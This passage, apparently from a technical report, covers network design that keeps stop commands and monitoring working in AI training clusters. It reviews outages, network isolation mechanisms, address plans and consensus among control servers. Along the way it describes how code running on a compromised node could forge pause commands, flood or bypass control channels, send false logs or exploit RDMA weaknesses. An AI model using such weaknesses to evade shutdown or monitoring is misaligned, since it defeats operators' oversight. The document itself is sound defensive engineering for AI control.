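After the outage, Rogers built a physically and logically separate management network with its own core. It also bought connections from other companies for its operations centre and critical sites, limited the routing information that its core routers accept, and gave its emergency staff backup phones. The CRTC found in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that the company's measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

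The remedy at Rogers broadly resembles what Facebook already had. Whether it works depends on details that Facebook didn't publish, such as whose cables the management network uses and whether anyone can log in when the main network is down. The connections from other companies are the most promising part because they don't rely on equipment that Rogers might misconfigure. Engineers using them would still need tools that work without name lookup, which failed at both Facebook and OpenAI.

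At Google, Facebook and Rogers, engineers had to travel to equipment they could not manage remotely. After deciding to stop a model, an operator who relies on the same fallback would still have to travel to the site, pass security checks and find the right machines.

### Intrusion at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected the network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The worm spread by sending copies of itself to random addresses, and the copies overloaded the plant's network until its computers could no longer communicate. According to the NRC's *Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), the operators' display of the reactor's main safety measurements was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant's process computer was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

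The plant's owner had a firewall that blocked the kind of traffic the worm used, but a consultant's line joined the company's network behind the firewall. The worm came in through that line and spread to the plant's network, which was linked to the company's. The NRC had issued an order about such connections nearly a year earlier. The company's IT staff handled the order but didn't tell the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. Those engineers also didn't know about a software update, released six months earlier, that would have prevented the infection.

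The worm existed only in the infected server's memory, so staff removed it by shutting the server down. They then disconnected the server, installed the update and reconnected it. Afterwards, the plant put a firewall between its own network and the company's, required staff to document all external connections, and set up a process for reviewing security updates.

Whoever wrote the worm didn't need to know about the display or forge a command to disable it. Code that a model writes could accidentally do the same kind of damage to a monitoring channel, for example by starting a program that floods a shared network (inferred). The damage would require a connection between the two networks, but no intent to hide anything.

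Regulators and critics disagreed about how serious the incident was. The NRC considered it insignificant because the systems that control and protect the reactor still worked. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that the two affected systems are used by operators to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents but don't formally count as safety equipment. The reactor had also been shut down since February 2002 and contained no fuel.

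Edward Markey (2003), a member of Congress, objected that "future computer worms will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". He suggested that plants had such displays because monitoring equipment had failed in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Markey has the stronger argument about the display, because it was meant to help operators recognise an accident. Losing it could have mattered even with every protection system working, unless operators had another way to read the same measurements. The operator of an AI cluster would make the same mistake by treating the stop button as safety-critical but not the monitor people use to decide when to press it.

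### Limits of the cases

These incidents show that such failures can happen, even at companies with large, experienced engineering teams. They don't show how common the failures are, because the cases were selected for having gone wrong. Estimating a failure rate would require counts of how many shared and separated networks operators ran over the same period and how often control failed on each, which the six accounts don't include. The accounts also likely leave out successes, since a company whose out-of-band network works may fix a fault before anyone outside notices.

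The evidence on remedies is weaker than the evidence on causes. Google, Facebook and OpenAI described changes they planned to make, but their accounts do not report how those changes performed in another outage. Google said its investigation was at an early stage. Xona Partners had more time and independence, but it relied mainly on information from Rogers, and the public version of its review has many deletions.

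Most of the accounts also describe networks unlike an AI cluster's. Equipment has changed a great deal since the two nuclear incidents, and a national telecoms network covers much longer distances than a single cluster's. OpenAI's is the only case from an AI company, and its account covers an outage of products for users and developers but not any effect on training jobs.

In all six incidents, staff were trying to restore or protect a service, not to stop a model. Stopping a model is easier in some ways, because staff can cut the power without first rebuilding a configuration. It could be harder if code running on the machines interfered with the command. Five of the incidents involved no known attacker, and the worm at Davis-Besse spread to random targets. The TRITON attack, in which intruders targeted the safety controllers of an industrial plant, is closer to the threat of code interfering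 with a shutdown.

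## How strong is each way of separating networks?

Separate cables and switches give the broadest protection, because they reduce congestion, dependency and intrusion. Mechanisms on shared equipment usually address only one of these. Labels and filters can keep a model's packets away from control servers, and priority queues can keep commands from waiting behind gradients, but neither helps when the shared switch fails. Encryption makes a command hard to forge but doesn't help deliver it.

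Most of these mechanisms check a field in each packet's header, such as an address or a label, against a table of what may pass. Their strength depends on who can write the header, who can change the table, and whether the model's code can reach the component that does the check.

### Separate cables and switches

Physical separation doesn't rely on any device to block packets. A training job's packets can't reach the control network if no cable leads there, even if a switch table contains an error. Gradient traffic can't delay control commands, and the control switches keep running if the training switches crash.

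The operator still has to trust the wiring and every machine connected to both networks, which often includes the GPU nodes. Code that takes over a node's operating system can send packets through any of the node's network ports, so the control network needs its own filters. The BMC is better protected, but on many servers the main operating system can reach it over an internal connection.

Separate networks can still fail together, as Facebook's did. They may share power or login servers, or one program may configure both sets of switches.

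### VLANs, routing tables and overlays

An engineer sets up VLANs by assigning each switch port a VLAN number. The switch labels packets arriving at a port with that port's number and delivers them only to ports in the same VLAN. The node normally never handles the label. A trunk port, however, carries several VLANs and accepts labels from the attached machine. If an engineer configures a node's port as a trunk by mistake, the node can choose which of those VLANs its packets enter.

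A router can keep networks apart by using a separate routing table for each. It looks up each packet only in the table assigned to the port where the packet arrived. If the training network's table has no route to the control subnet, the router discards any training packet addressed to that subnet. Engineers sometimes copy routes between tables so that both networks can reach a shared service, and each copied route may let traffic cross between them.

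In an overlay network such as VXLAN, each packet travels in a wrapper that carries a network number. The switch at the far end removes the wrapper and delivers the packet only to ports in that network. In NVIDIA's B300 SuperPOD, the leaf switches, which machines plug into, add and remove the wrappers, so nodes don't choose their own numbers. However, VXLAN doesn't verify who made a wrapper, so the operator has to stop nodes from sending ready-wrapped packets to the switches. The switches also need a protocol to exchange information about which machines are behind them, and a fault in that protocol can cut off both commands and training traffic.

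These mechanisms guard against intrusion, but how well they do so depends on how well engineers configure them. None of them reserves capacity or keeps working if the switch fails.

Switches can also require a machine to identify itself before it joins a network. The cloud provider Oracle does this on its Ethernet training networks, using a standard called 802.1X. Once a machine has authenticated, Oracle configures its port for the customer's cluster. The authentication system is on a different network, so congestion on the training network doesn't stop machines from authenticating.

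### Filter lists

A filter list usually checks five header fields: the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the protocol. The device applies the first rule that matches. A careful engineer ends the list with a rule that refuses everything else. A rule might let only the scheduler's address send commands to the nodes. Such rules are easier to write if machines have fixed addresses.

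A filter's strength depends heavily on where it runs. Code that takes over a node can disable a filter in the node's operating system, but not one in a switch. NVIDIA accordingly requires its cloud partners to specify which technology enforces their filters and where it sits in the packet's path.

Ordinary filters can't distinguish between two programs on one machine if both use the same address. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) proposes doing this with two switches. The first attaches the user's permissions to each connection, and the second reads them before the connection reaches the server. In the paper's example, the second switch blocks a malicious program running under a restricted account but lets another user's program through. In an AI cluster, this could let an administrator's tool reach the scheduler while blocking a job on the same machine from doing so (inferred).

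Filters can also reduce congestion by discarding traffic that shouldn't be there, as the firewalls at Browns Ferry were meant to do. Filters don't help when legitimate traffic fills the link.

### InfiniBand partitions and the subnet manager

InfiniBand has partitions instead of VLANs. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key, in which 15 bits identify the partition and one bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. According to NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide, the receiver discards the packet if the partition doesn't match or if both sides are only limited members. If an operator makes a control server the only full member of a partition and the nodes limited members, the nodes can exchange packets with the server but not with each other within that partition.

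A program called the subnet manager writes the tables of keys. An application can choose only from the entries in its own card's table. IETF's *InfiniBand Partitioning* describes key checks as mandatory in network cards but optional in switches. Checking only in the card is weak if the model's code controls the node, because the separation then depends entirely on the card's firmware. Oracle gives customers full administrator rights on its machines, so it checks keys in both the cards and the switches and lets the cards load only signed firmware.

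InfiniBand's default settings separate nodes less than an operator might expect. According to NVIDIA's manual for UFM, its software for managing InfiniBand, every card port starts as a full member of the default partition. Nodes in different partitions can therefore still communicate through the default one. In its practical guidelines, NVIDIA tells administrators to make all nodes limited members of the default partition. It now also sells preset security profiles that it says cut this configuration work from hours or days to minutes.

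#### Protecting the subnet manager

Partition keys don't apply to the subnet manager's own packets. A node that could forge those packets could rewrite the partition key tables, so devices accept changes only from a sender with the right management key. Oracle gives every device a different management key and replaces the keys daily. It also configures the network cards to block customers' machines from sending these packets. According to NVIDIA's partitioning documentation, partition guarantees depend on "a properly hardened UFM and subnet manager".

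NVIDIA makes stronger claims in a blog post, which says that fixed hardware identities make spoofing "nearly impossible" in InfiniBand and that partitions are stronger than VLANs because chips enforce them. But Oracle found that a customer with administrator rights could change a card's identity. When the subnet manager detects two cards with the same identity, it may disable both, cutting off the legitimate machine too. Oracle fixed this by recording every card's identity at the factory and giving the subnet manager a complete map of which card belongs on which port.

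Oracle's account is more convincing, partly because NVIDIA's security guide warns that an untrusted card could spoof its identity and recommends the same kind of map. The comparison with VLANs also overstates InfiniBand's advantage, because switch chips commonly check VLAN labels in hardware too, and software fills in the tables in both cases.

A standby subnet manager can take over if the first one fails. To allow recovery, a device can drop its key protection if it reports a wrong key and the manager doesn't answer within a set period. Setting the period to zero keeps the protection on indefinitely, but a replacement manager without the keys might then be unable to take control (inferred).

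InfiniBand also divides each link into lanes with separate queues. *A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) describes up to 15 lanes for data and one for management. The management lane belongs to the subnet manager, so a pause command from the scheduler would travel as ordinary data. An operator could still interrupt a job by having the subnet manager remove its nodes from their partition, as Oracle does with a machine that a customer gives up. This would stop the nodes from exchanging gradients, but each could still do whatever it can do alone (inferred).

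### Encrypted sessions and forged packets

In an authenticated session, the sender attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the receiver discards any message whose code doesn't match. Encryption hides the contents. These protections work across any network, but someone who controls a switch can still delay or drop messages. Both protections also require valid keys and sometimes a login server.

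RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets network cards copy data between machines' memories, was not built with such protection. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed study presented at USENIX Security, found that RDMA's security mechanisms were inadequate against attackers on the network or on the machines themselves. The researchers impersonated other senders, accessed memory without permission and denied service to other users. Taranov (2021) counts ten vulnerabilities, six working attacks and eight proposed mitigations in the study.

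The basic weakness is that InfiniBand's keys are access tokens, which anyone who reads a packet can copy. In an earlier paper, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues proposed sRDMA, a protocol in which network cards authenticate and encrypt the traffic, and built a version with programmable cards.

Encrypting traffic between machines can still leave programs on the same machine exposed to each other. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) showed that an ordinary user could insert packets into another program's RDMA connection if both programs used the same network card. The attack worked even when the link used IPsec, a common encryption standard, because the card sent both users' packets through the same protected channel. IPsec did stop attacks from other machines. The experiments assumed that the operator had not split the card into virtual cards for different users.

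The team used this weakness to read and change data on remote disks. The same weakness could threaten activity logs if the log store and the model's job use RDMA through the same card (inferred).

Taranov suggests adding the sender's connection number to each packet, securing the transport itself, or having the application authenticate every request. Taranov also suggests having the network look for forged packets. Xing, Hsu and colleagues took this approach in Bedrock, which uses programmable network hardware to check senders, control access and keep logs. They report that it needs no changes to network cards or operating systems and doesn't slow data transfers.

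The most useful fix for stop commands is for the program that carries them out to check who issued them. Operators can do this without waiting for new network cards.

### Priority queues, reserved bandwidth and rate limits

A switch port sends one packet at a time and holds the rest in queues. With strict priority, it empties the control queue before taking anything from the training queue. With reserved bandwidth, the control queue gets a guaranteed share of the link and training can use the rest. The switch uses a label in each packet's header to choose a queue, so the first switch on the path should overwrite any priority labels that nodes set. Otherwise, a job could mark its gradients as urgent and put them in the same queue as a stop command.

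A hardware rate limit gives each sender an allowance that refills at a fixed rate. Once the sender has used it up, the network card or switch delays or discards further packets. Limiting training traffic can leave room for commands. Operators can also limit control traffic to protect the devices that receive it. Oracle, for example, caps certain management messages to the subnet manager, in total and per machine, so customers can't overwhelm it. A limit on control traffic has to leave room for a burst of stop orders, since an operator may need to pause thousands of nodes at once.

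#### A stop command on a busy switch

Suppose a control server sends a 300-byte pause order to a node through a switch with 64 megabytes of memory and 100-gigabit ports. A training job is sending data to the same node as fast as the port can carry it.

Without priority, the order joins the end of the queue. If training packets nearly fill the switch's memory ahead of it, the order waits about 5 milliseconds. If there is no room left, the switch drops it. If the sender waits 0.2 seconds before resending and doubles the wait after each failure, three drops delay the order by 1.4 seconds before the fourth attempt.

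Queues on a well-tuned training network should be much shorter. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), who work at NVIDIA, estimate in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* that queues caused by slow load balancing add about 20 microseconds to the slowest deliveries. But many such networks avoid dropping packets by telling senders to pause. Khashab and colleagues warn that this can spread congestion and hold up traffic behind a blocked packet. An order on such a network might have to wait at several switches, even if it is never dropped.

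With strict priority, the order waits only for the packet already leaving the port, as long as no other urgent messages are ahead of it. Sending a large packet of 9,000 bytes takes about 0.7 microseconds, roughly 1/7,000 of the worst wait without priority. The operator also needs to reserve some of the switch's memory for the control queue, or training packets could fill it all and leave no room for the order.

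If the switch loses power, a command can't get through, whatever its priority, and neither can any copies the sender resends. Deleting the control VLAN from the port has the same effect. An engineer might also assign the urgent label to the training queue by mistake. That error is harder to notice because commands would arrive normally while the network was quiet and be delayed only when a job filled the link.

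If the control channel has its own 1-gigabit switch, the order might wait 12 microseconds behind one 1,500-byte packet. That is longer than under the priority queue because the link is slower, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. The separate switch is worth having because the order can still arrive when the training switch is off or misconfigured. The control switch can also fail, so an operator who depends on it would want a second one with separate power.

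### When jobs share a network card

Priority in a switch doesn't prevent shortages inside a network card. An RDMA card keeps details of its open connections in a small, fast memory, which is about 2 megabytes on NVIDIA's ConnectX-6. If one job fills this memory, the card must keep fetching other jobs' connection details from the server, which slows those jobs even if the link has spare capacity.

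In the preprint *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect, which Kong and colleagues had reported in a peer-reviewed study in 2023. A neighbouring job reduced a victim's throughput from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second, even though the 100-gigabit link carried only about 38 in total. With either of two programs designed to share bandwidth fairly, the victim still lost 87 or 88 percent of its throughput. According to Wang and colleagues, Kong's team had also found that virtual cards and hardware traffic classes do not isolate this memory.

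Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Noisy Neighbor*, found a similar problem on NVIDIA's BlueField-3. They gave each container its own virtual card, but a hostile container still cut its neighbour's bandwidth from 26.6 to 1.6 gigabits per second. In the worst case they measured, latency rose more than a thousandfold. Their test used only two servers, but Wang's team found a similar result, so the problem is probably not specific to their setup.

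The best-tested fix is a limit on how many connections each job can open. Wang and colleagues used one on the ConnectX-6 to reduce the victim's loss from 94.5 percent to 0.08 percent. The limit has to be tight, because on a BlueField-3 the victim still lost 13.8 percent of its bandwidth when the neighbour could open eight connections. It lost 93.4 percent when the neighbour could open 100 and nothing when it could open four.

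This limit isn't a security barrier, because the software that applies it runs inside the job's own process, where a hostile job could tamper with it. Wang and colleagues add a cap in the operating system to contain the damage. They also describe Harmonic, a peer-reviewed system from 2024 that uses extra hardware to monitor the server's requests to the card. Kim and colleagues propose having the card slow down heavy users but have not built this.

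Cards can provide better isolation if designers give each user separate hardware. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes fbnic, a large data-centre operator's own card, which several servers share. When the operator restarted, reinstalled and overloaded one server, the others kept sending data at full speed, apart from normal protocol overhead. The overloaded server's connection recorded over a million pause signals, while the others recorded fewer than 60. The operator was testing its own product, but it based the tests on real incidents with vendors' shared cards. The tests did not cover jobs sharing a server.

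In the RDMA tests, the affected traffic was other RDMA transfers. A stop command sent over TCP doesn't need the same stored connection details, so it might be affected less, but the tests don't show whether it would be. The safest response is to keep commands on a different network card from the training job. In the GB200 SuperPOD, in-band traffic is already off the GPUs' network cards, but it shares a pair of DPUs with storage. Heavy storage traffic could still affect commands (inferred).

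### Rules enforced on a DPU

A DPU can apply filters, overlay labels and rate limits at the node while keeping them out of reach of the host's operating system. According to *SADRA* (2026), every request passes through the DPU, and the host can submit requests but can't change the DPU's rules or bypass its checks.

Whether this is true depends on how the operator has set up the DPU. *SkimROOT* (2025) describes two modes. In embedded mode, the DPU handles all traffic in and out. In separated host mode, it acts as another server and the host's traffic can bypass it, so it provides little separation. *Performance Characteristics of the BlueField-2 SmartNIC* (2021) describes a third, restricted mode on an older DPU, which works like embedded mode but limits what the host can do to the DPU.

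NVIDIA says that even attackers who control the host "cannot tamper with or bypass" the rules enforced by its newest BlueField card, BlueField-4, and that the card can enforce those rules at up to 800 gigabits per second. It also says its Argus software can detect threats by reading the host's memory from the card. If that works as described, a monitor could keep sending alerts after the model's code had taken over the node.

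These are a vendor's claims about its own product. The independent tests from 2025 and 2026 described above used the previous model, BlueField-3, and measured whether one job could slow another. They didn't test whether a compromised host could bypass the card's rules, and no independent test of that seems to be public. Wang and colleagues ran their card in a mode where the host's processor handled the RDMA commands, so their result is weak evidence about rules on the DPU's own processor.

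The DPU is also a computer that needs updates and passwords. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) warns that programs running on such cards are poorly isolated from each other, so a fault in one can endanger the rest. An operator might therefore keep storage software off the DPU that enforces the rules for stop commands. If the DPU crashes, the node loses any network that runs through it, though a power-off through the BMC's own port could still work.

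### One-way links for logs

A one-way link, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If a cluster exports its logs this way, an attacker who takes over the log store can't use the link to reach the machines. The operator still has to trust the hardware and make sure no other cable joins the two sides.

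The receiver can't acknowledge what it gets, so the sender can't detect when a log entry is lost. Designers compensate by numbering the entries, adding redundant data for error correction, and sometimes sending everything more than once. The log store can detect a gap in the numbering but can't request the missing entry over the same link.

A one-way link doesn't make the logs trustworthy, because code on the node can still send false or malicious entries or flood the link. If staff at the log store see something alarming, they need a different path to send a stop command.

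### The mechanisms compared

The table assumes correct configuration.

| Mechanism | Congestion | Dependency | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cables and switches | Prevents delay from model traffic | Reduces it, unless the networks share power, name lookup or tools | Removes direct paths, but not paths through machines on both networks |
| VLANs and separate routing tables | No protection | No protection | Blocks other networks' packets if nodes can't choose their labels |
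| Overlay networks | No protection | No protection; adds reliance on a protocol between switches | Blocks other networks' packets if nodes can't forge wrappers |
| Filter lists | Discard unwanted traffic only | No protection | Block chosen machines, but usually not individual programs |
| InfiniBand partitions | No protection | No protection; add reliance on the subnet manager | Block other partitions if the subnet manager is secure |
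| Encrypted and authenticated sessions | No protection | No protection; add reliance on keys and perhaps a login server | Prevent forgery, but not blocking |
| Priority queues and reserved bandwidth | Prevent long waits at switches, but not shortages in cards | No protection | No protection |
| Hardware rate limits | Limit floods | No protection | No protection |
| Rules on a DPU | Can limit a node's traffic | No protection; add reliance on the DPU | Block the host's packets if it can't bypass the card, as NVIDIA claims |
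| One-way links | Keep logs off shared links | Reduce it for logs; can't carry commands back | Block the return path, but not false or malicious entries |

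## Why use separate subnets and fixed addresses?

Separate subnets let an operator write one rule for thousands of machines. Fixed addresses let a stop command reach its target even when the services that look up or assign addresses have failed. Neither is a barrier by itself, because a router passes packets between subnets unless a filter blocks them, and software can put any source address on a packet.

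### What a subnet adds to a separate link

Even a control network with its own cables often connects to other networks through a larger switch, as in NVIDIA's SuperPOD, or through a shared server. A filter has to control what traffic can cross at those points. If the BMCs' addresses are scattered among those of other machines, the filter needs separate rules for each BMC.

Suppose five control servers must be able to reach 2,048 BMCs. One rule for each pair of machines would require 10,240 rules, and staff would have to edit them whenever a replacement machine arrived with a new address. A single rule can replace them all if it names two address blocks, one for the servers and one for the BMCs.

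Blocks help auditors for the same reason. An auditor who finds a workload's address in a BMC's connection records knows something is wrong before identifying the machine that used it. Eckert and colleagues give their self-configuring control network its own address space partly to make traffic easier to trace, debug and filter.

Subnets also limit broadcasts, which normally stop at a router. A flood of broadcasts from workloads, like the one suspected at Browns Ferry, wouldn't reach BMCs in a different subnet. But packets between machines in the same subnet don't usually pass through a router, so a filter on the router can't stop one BMC from attacking another, and the switches need their own rules for that.

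Two subnets on the same cable or VLAN provide very little separation, because a machine on one can join the other by changing its address.

### An address plan for 2,048 nodes

The plan uses /20 address blocks, such as 10.10.0.0/20, because a /21 block is too small for 2,048 nodes and a router. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, written as four numbers from 0 to 255. The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share. A /21 block leaves 11 bits free, which makes 2,048 addresses. The first identifies the block and the last is for broadcasts, so only 2,046 can go to machines.

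| Block | Used for | Usable addresses | Last usable address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10.0.0/20 | BMCs | 4,094 | 10.10.15.254 |
| 10.20.0.0/20 | Control agents | 4,094 | 10.20.15.254 |
| 10.30.0.0/28 | Control servers | 14 | 10.30.0.14 |
| 10.128.0.0/9 | Workloads | 8,388,606 | 10.255.255.254 |

A control agent is a small program on a node's main system that carries out pause commands and sends alerts and logs. It is ordinary software, not an AI agent. The workload block has about 4,096 addresses per node, enough to give each container its own.

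A node's number determines both of its control addresses. Node 1,500 has its BMC at 10.10.5.220 and its control agent at 10.20.5.220, because 1,500 is 5 × 256 + 220. Staff can work out these addresses by hand if they lose access to their records.

A filter around the three control blocks needs only a few rules:

- Control servers may send power commands to BMCs.
- Control servers may send pause commands to control agents.
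- Control agents may send alerts and logs to control servers.
- Replies may return on connections that these rules allow.
- The filter refuses everything else.

Each allow rule should also name a protocol and port, so that a control agent can deliver an alert but can't log in to a control server. Replication traffic between control servers stays inside their subnet, so it needs no rule here. Staff consoles would need their own small address block, with permission to reach only the control servers.

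Refusing traffic by default keeps workloads out of all three blocks and stops one node's agent from commanding another node's BMC. It also stops BMCs from starting connections, so the control servers have to poll them for hardware warnings. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000) advises administrators to log dropped packets to help spot suspicious activity. In this plan, even one refused packet from a workload to a BMC would deserve attention.

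With all 2,048 BMCs in one subnet, a broadcast from any of them reaches the rest. To limit this, an operator could divide the /20 into 16 subnets of 128 BMCs each. The filter rules could still cover the whole /20, but the simple numbering of nodes would have to change.

### Addresses that work during a failure

With static assignment, an engineer or a setup tool stores the address in the machine. With reserved dynamic assignment, the machine requests its address at startup from a server running DHCP, the usual protocol for handing out addresses. The server keeps a table that matches each network port's built-in hardware address to an IP address, so the machine gets the same one each time.

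DHCP reservations are easier to manage than static addresses because staff edit one table instead of thousands of machines. But if the DHCP server is down when a BMC restarts or is due to renew its address, the BMC may end up without that address, and a power-off command can't reach it. Static assignment removes that risk. An operator can get most of both advantages by keeping one central table and using a tool to write static addresses from it to the machines.

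Static addresses also make filters simpler, because the filters don't need an exception for DHCP requests. A machine requesting an address doesn't have one yet, so it sends the request with 0.0.0.0 as its source address. Ferguson and Senie advise administrators of networks that use DHCP to let these packets through.

The control network should also avoid relying on name lookup, which failed in the outages at OpenAI and Facebook. If the control servers store the BMCs' addresses, they can send a power-off command without looking up a name. Staff can still use names for everyday work.

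#### Why control servers need known addresses

A group of servers that decides by majority needs a list of its members. Kubernetes keeps its state in the etcd database, which usually runs on several servers. etcd's *Clustering Guide* describes a static start, in which every initial member receives the same list of names and addresses. If a member's own address differs from the one on the list, etcd stops with an error. It also prevents a server with a different list from joining.

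If nobody knows the members' addresses in advance, which is common on cloud and DHCP networks, the members need an existing etcd cluster, a public internet service or name lookup to find each other. They need this only when the operator first builds the group, but an operator might have to rebuild a group of control servers after a serious failure, when those services may be down too (inferred).

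Ceph, a widely used storage system, is stricter. Its central servers, called monitors, keep a map of the storage system and don't watch models. According to Ceph's *Adding/Removing Monitors*, existing monitors "are not supposed to change their IP addresses". They find each other through addresses in a shared map, and a majority of them must agree to every change in it. Clients also rely on these addresses. Ceph's *Monitor Config Reference* explains that they connect to one monitor to learn where everything else is.

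To change a monitor's address safely, staff add a new monitor at the new address, wait for it to join the quorum and then remove the old one. Moving all the monitors to a subnet that can't communicate with the old one is harder, because staff have to stop every monitor, install a new map on each by hand and restart them.

Control servers built like this couldn't issue a stop order during such a move (inferred), so the operator should choose a subnet with spare addresses. The /28 in the plan can hold five control servers, five replacements and a router, with three addresses left over.

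### Why an address doesn't prove who sent a command

The sender of a packet fills in the source address and can forge it. Code that controls node 1,500 could put a control server's address, such as 10.30.0.2, on a false pause command and send it to another node. The filter would let the packet through because its source and destination addresses are both permitted. Forgery works best with commands that fit in one packet, because any reply goes to the real owner of the address.

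Ferguson and Senie describe the standard defence, BCP 38, in which a router accepts a packet from a link only if its source address belongs to the address block at the other end of that link. They proposed this for internet providers, whose customers could otherwise hide where a flood of packets came from. Savola (2004), in *Ingress Filtering for Multihomed Networks*, points out that these checks also protect the network that makes them, which is the main benefit for a cluster.

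The best place for the check is the switch port where the node plugs in. The port for node 1,500 would accept only traffic from that node's control-agent and workload addresses, so the switch would drop the false pause command.

A looser check might accept any address in the control agents' block. Ferguson and Senie warn that a sender can still forge the address of another machine in the permitted block. Node 1,500, for example, could send log entries that seemed to come from node 1,501. Eckert and Behringer note that syslog, a common logging protocol, uses the source address to identify the device that sent a message. Staff who relied on that address could investigate or stop the wrong node.

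Even a strict check confirms only where a packet entered the network. An intruder who takes over a control server can send commands from its address, and someone can unplug the server, connect a laptop to the same port and use that address.

The BMC or control agent must therefore authenticate each command cryptographically before executing it. Each command also needs a sequence number or timestamp, because otherwise an intruder could record an old command and send it again.

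The etcd guide describes a secure setup in which every member has its own certificate, signed by a shared authority. etcd can also generate keys automatically, but this only encrypts the traffic and doesn't authenticate the connections, so an operator who chose this option could have an encrypted connection to an impostor server.

Authentication also can't guarantee that a control agent's reports are true. Code that has taken over a node can sign messages with the agent's key, so a correctly signed all-clear shows which node sent it but not whether that node is safe. Address checks remain useful alongside signatures because they discard forged packets before a BMC's small processor has to examine them.

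### Objections to fixed addresses

Fixed addresses are predictable, so anyone who learns the numbering pattern can work out the address of every BMC. Hiding the addresses wouldn't help for long, because an intruder sending 1,000 probes a second could try the whole /20 block in about four seconds. The default refusal is a better defence, since it stops a workload's probes from reaching the BMCs. Eckert and colleagues don't treat their permanent addresses as sensitive, because untrusted devices never see them. That argument is weaker for control agents, which run on the same machines as the model's code.

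Stale address records are a more serious problem. Red Hat's *Ceph MON IP addresses are not updated for running VMs* describes a fault in OpenStack, a system for running private clouds. After staff replaced a control server with one that had a different address, the settings of running virtual machines still contained the old Ceph monitor addresses. Georget (2024) described a similar worry during a hardware replacement in a mailing list message, *Replacing Ceph Monitors for Openstack*. The monitors' own map was correct, but OpenStack's file-sharing service seemed to have the old addresses written into it.

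The best remedy for nodes is to tie each address to a slot in the rack, so a replacement takes over the old node's address. But if staff move node 1,500 elsewhere and put another machine in its slot, a power-off command meant for node 1,500 will stop the new machine. The control server can prevent this by checking the BMC's certificate before it sends the command.

Control servers are harder to replace in this way because the old and new servers run at the same time in Ceph's safe procedure, and so need different addresses. Filter rules that cover the whole /28 keep working, but staff have to update any program that stores individual addresses.

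People also make mistakes when they enter addresses by hand. The plan has 4,096 addresses for BMCs and control agents, so if staff mistyped one in a thousand, about four would be wrong. Calculating addresses from node numbers avoids most of this typing, and software can compare the table with the live network.

Errors in filter rules can be harder to notice. If an engineer typed /21 instead of /20 in the rule for power commands, the rule would cover nodes 1 to 2,047 but not node 2,048, whose BMC is at 10.10.8.0. A test on any other node would succeed, so an operator should test the path to every node, not just a sample.

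The cluster is unlikely to run out of addresses at this scale. The three control blocks use 8,208 of the 16.8 million private addresses that begin with 10, or about 0.05 percent. The blocks for BMCs and control agents each have room for almost twice as many nodes. If the cluster outgrew them, the operator could use the gaps in the plan to widen the BMC block to 10.10.0.0/16, which has 65,534 usable addresses, but staff would have to change a setting on every BMC. Overlapping addresses are a more likely problem, because any organisation can use these private addresses. Two clusters with the same plan can't join their networks without renumbering one cluster or translating addresses between them.

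### The self-configuring alternative

In RFC 8994, Eckert and colleagues specify a control network that needs no hand-written address plan. Each device receives a certificate that contains its permanent address. The device creates a separate routing table for control traffic, looks for neighbours on all its links and checks their certificates. It then builds an encrypted tunnel to each neighbour that passes, and a routing protocol finds paths across the tunnels. Part of each address is a 40-bit hash of the network's name, so two networks are very unlikely to have overlapping addresses.

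Like the addresses in the hand-written plan, these are fixed and belong to a separate block. The main difference is that engineers configure almost nothing, so they have few chances to make a mistake. The network works even if the cabling is wrong, as long as some physical path connects the devices. It would fail if the routers crashed as they did at Rogers, because its tunnels run through the same equipment (inferred).

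The design depends on certificates instead of DHCP. If the network splits in two, both halves keep working, but devices may be unable to join the network or renew their certificates until they can reach the certificate authority.

The bigger drawback for an AI cluster is that every device with a valid certificate is a trusted member. Eckert and colleagues call attacks by compromised members the biggest challenge. If GPU nodes were members, code that took over a node would be inside the control network (inferred). Nodes are trusted much less under the hand-written plan, because its default refusal also applies to them.

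In RFC 8368, Eckert and Behringer write that a physically separate network costs too much for many smaller providers and most companies, but they concede that an in-band substitute "can never fully achieve the same level of separation". The substitute is also often slower, because network devices may have to forward its traffic in software. They recommend sending large transfers, such as software downloads, over the ordinary network. A stop command is small enough that the lower speed doesn't matter, but a cluster's activity logs could overload the slower path (inferred).

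The self-configuring network also supports only IPv6, the newer and longer form of internet address. Management software that handles only IPv4 needs a translator, which Eckert and Behringer accept as a temporary workaround. The network's addresses don't show where a device is, so Eckert and Behringer suggest giving devices names that do. An operator who did this would want to keep a copy of the names on the control servers. Otherwise, commands to stop could again depend on name lookup.

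For a single cluster that already has management cables, the hand-written plan is better because it is simpler and requires trusting fewer machines. The self-configuring network is more useful between distant sites, where a second set of cables costs the most.

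## How is replication between control servers kept on time?

Control servers stay in agreement by exchanging small messages several times a second. On a fast network, these messages can wait behind a full switch queue without harm. They arrive too late when a link drops packets repeatedly, or when bulk copying fills a slow link. A dedicated replication network makes both problems less likely, but it can fail while the rest of the control network still works.

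### How several servers agree on a pause

Two control servers are safer than one if a machine crashes, but not if the link between them breaks. Neither could detect whether the other had crashed. If both carried on, one might accept an order to pause a job while the other accepted an order to resume it. A majority quorum prevents this, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one server.

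*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, which etcd uses to reach a quorum. A typical group has five servers, one leader and four followers, and can survive the loss of any two. Suppose an operator's tool sends the leader an order to pause a job. The leader adds the order to the end of its log and sends a copy to every follower. Once two followers have stored it, three of the five servers have the order and Raft treats it as committed. The leader then carries it out and replies to the tool without waiting for the two slowest followers.

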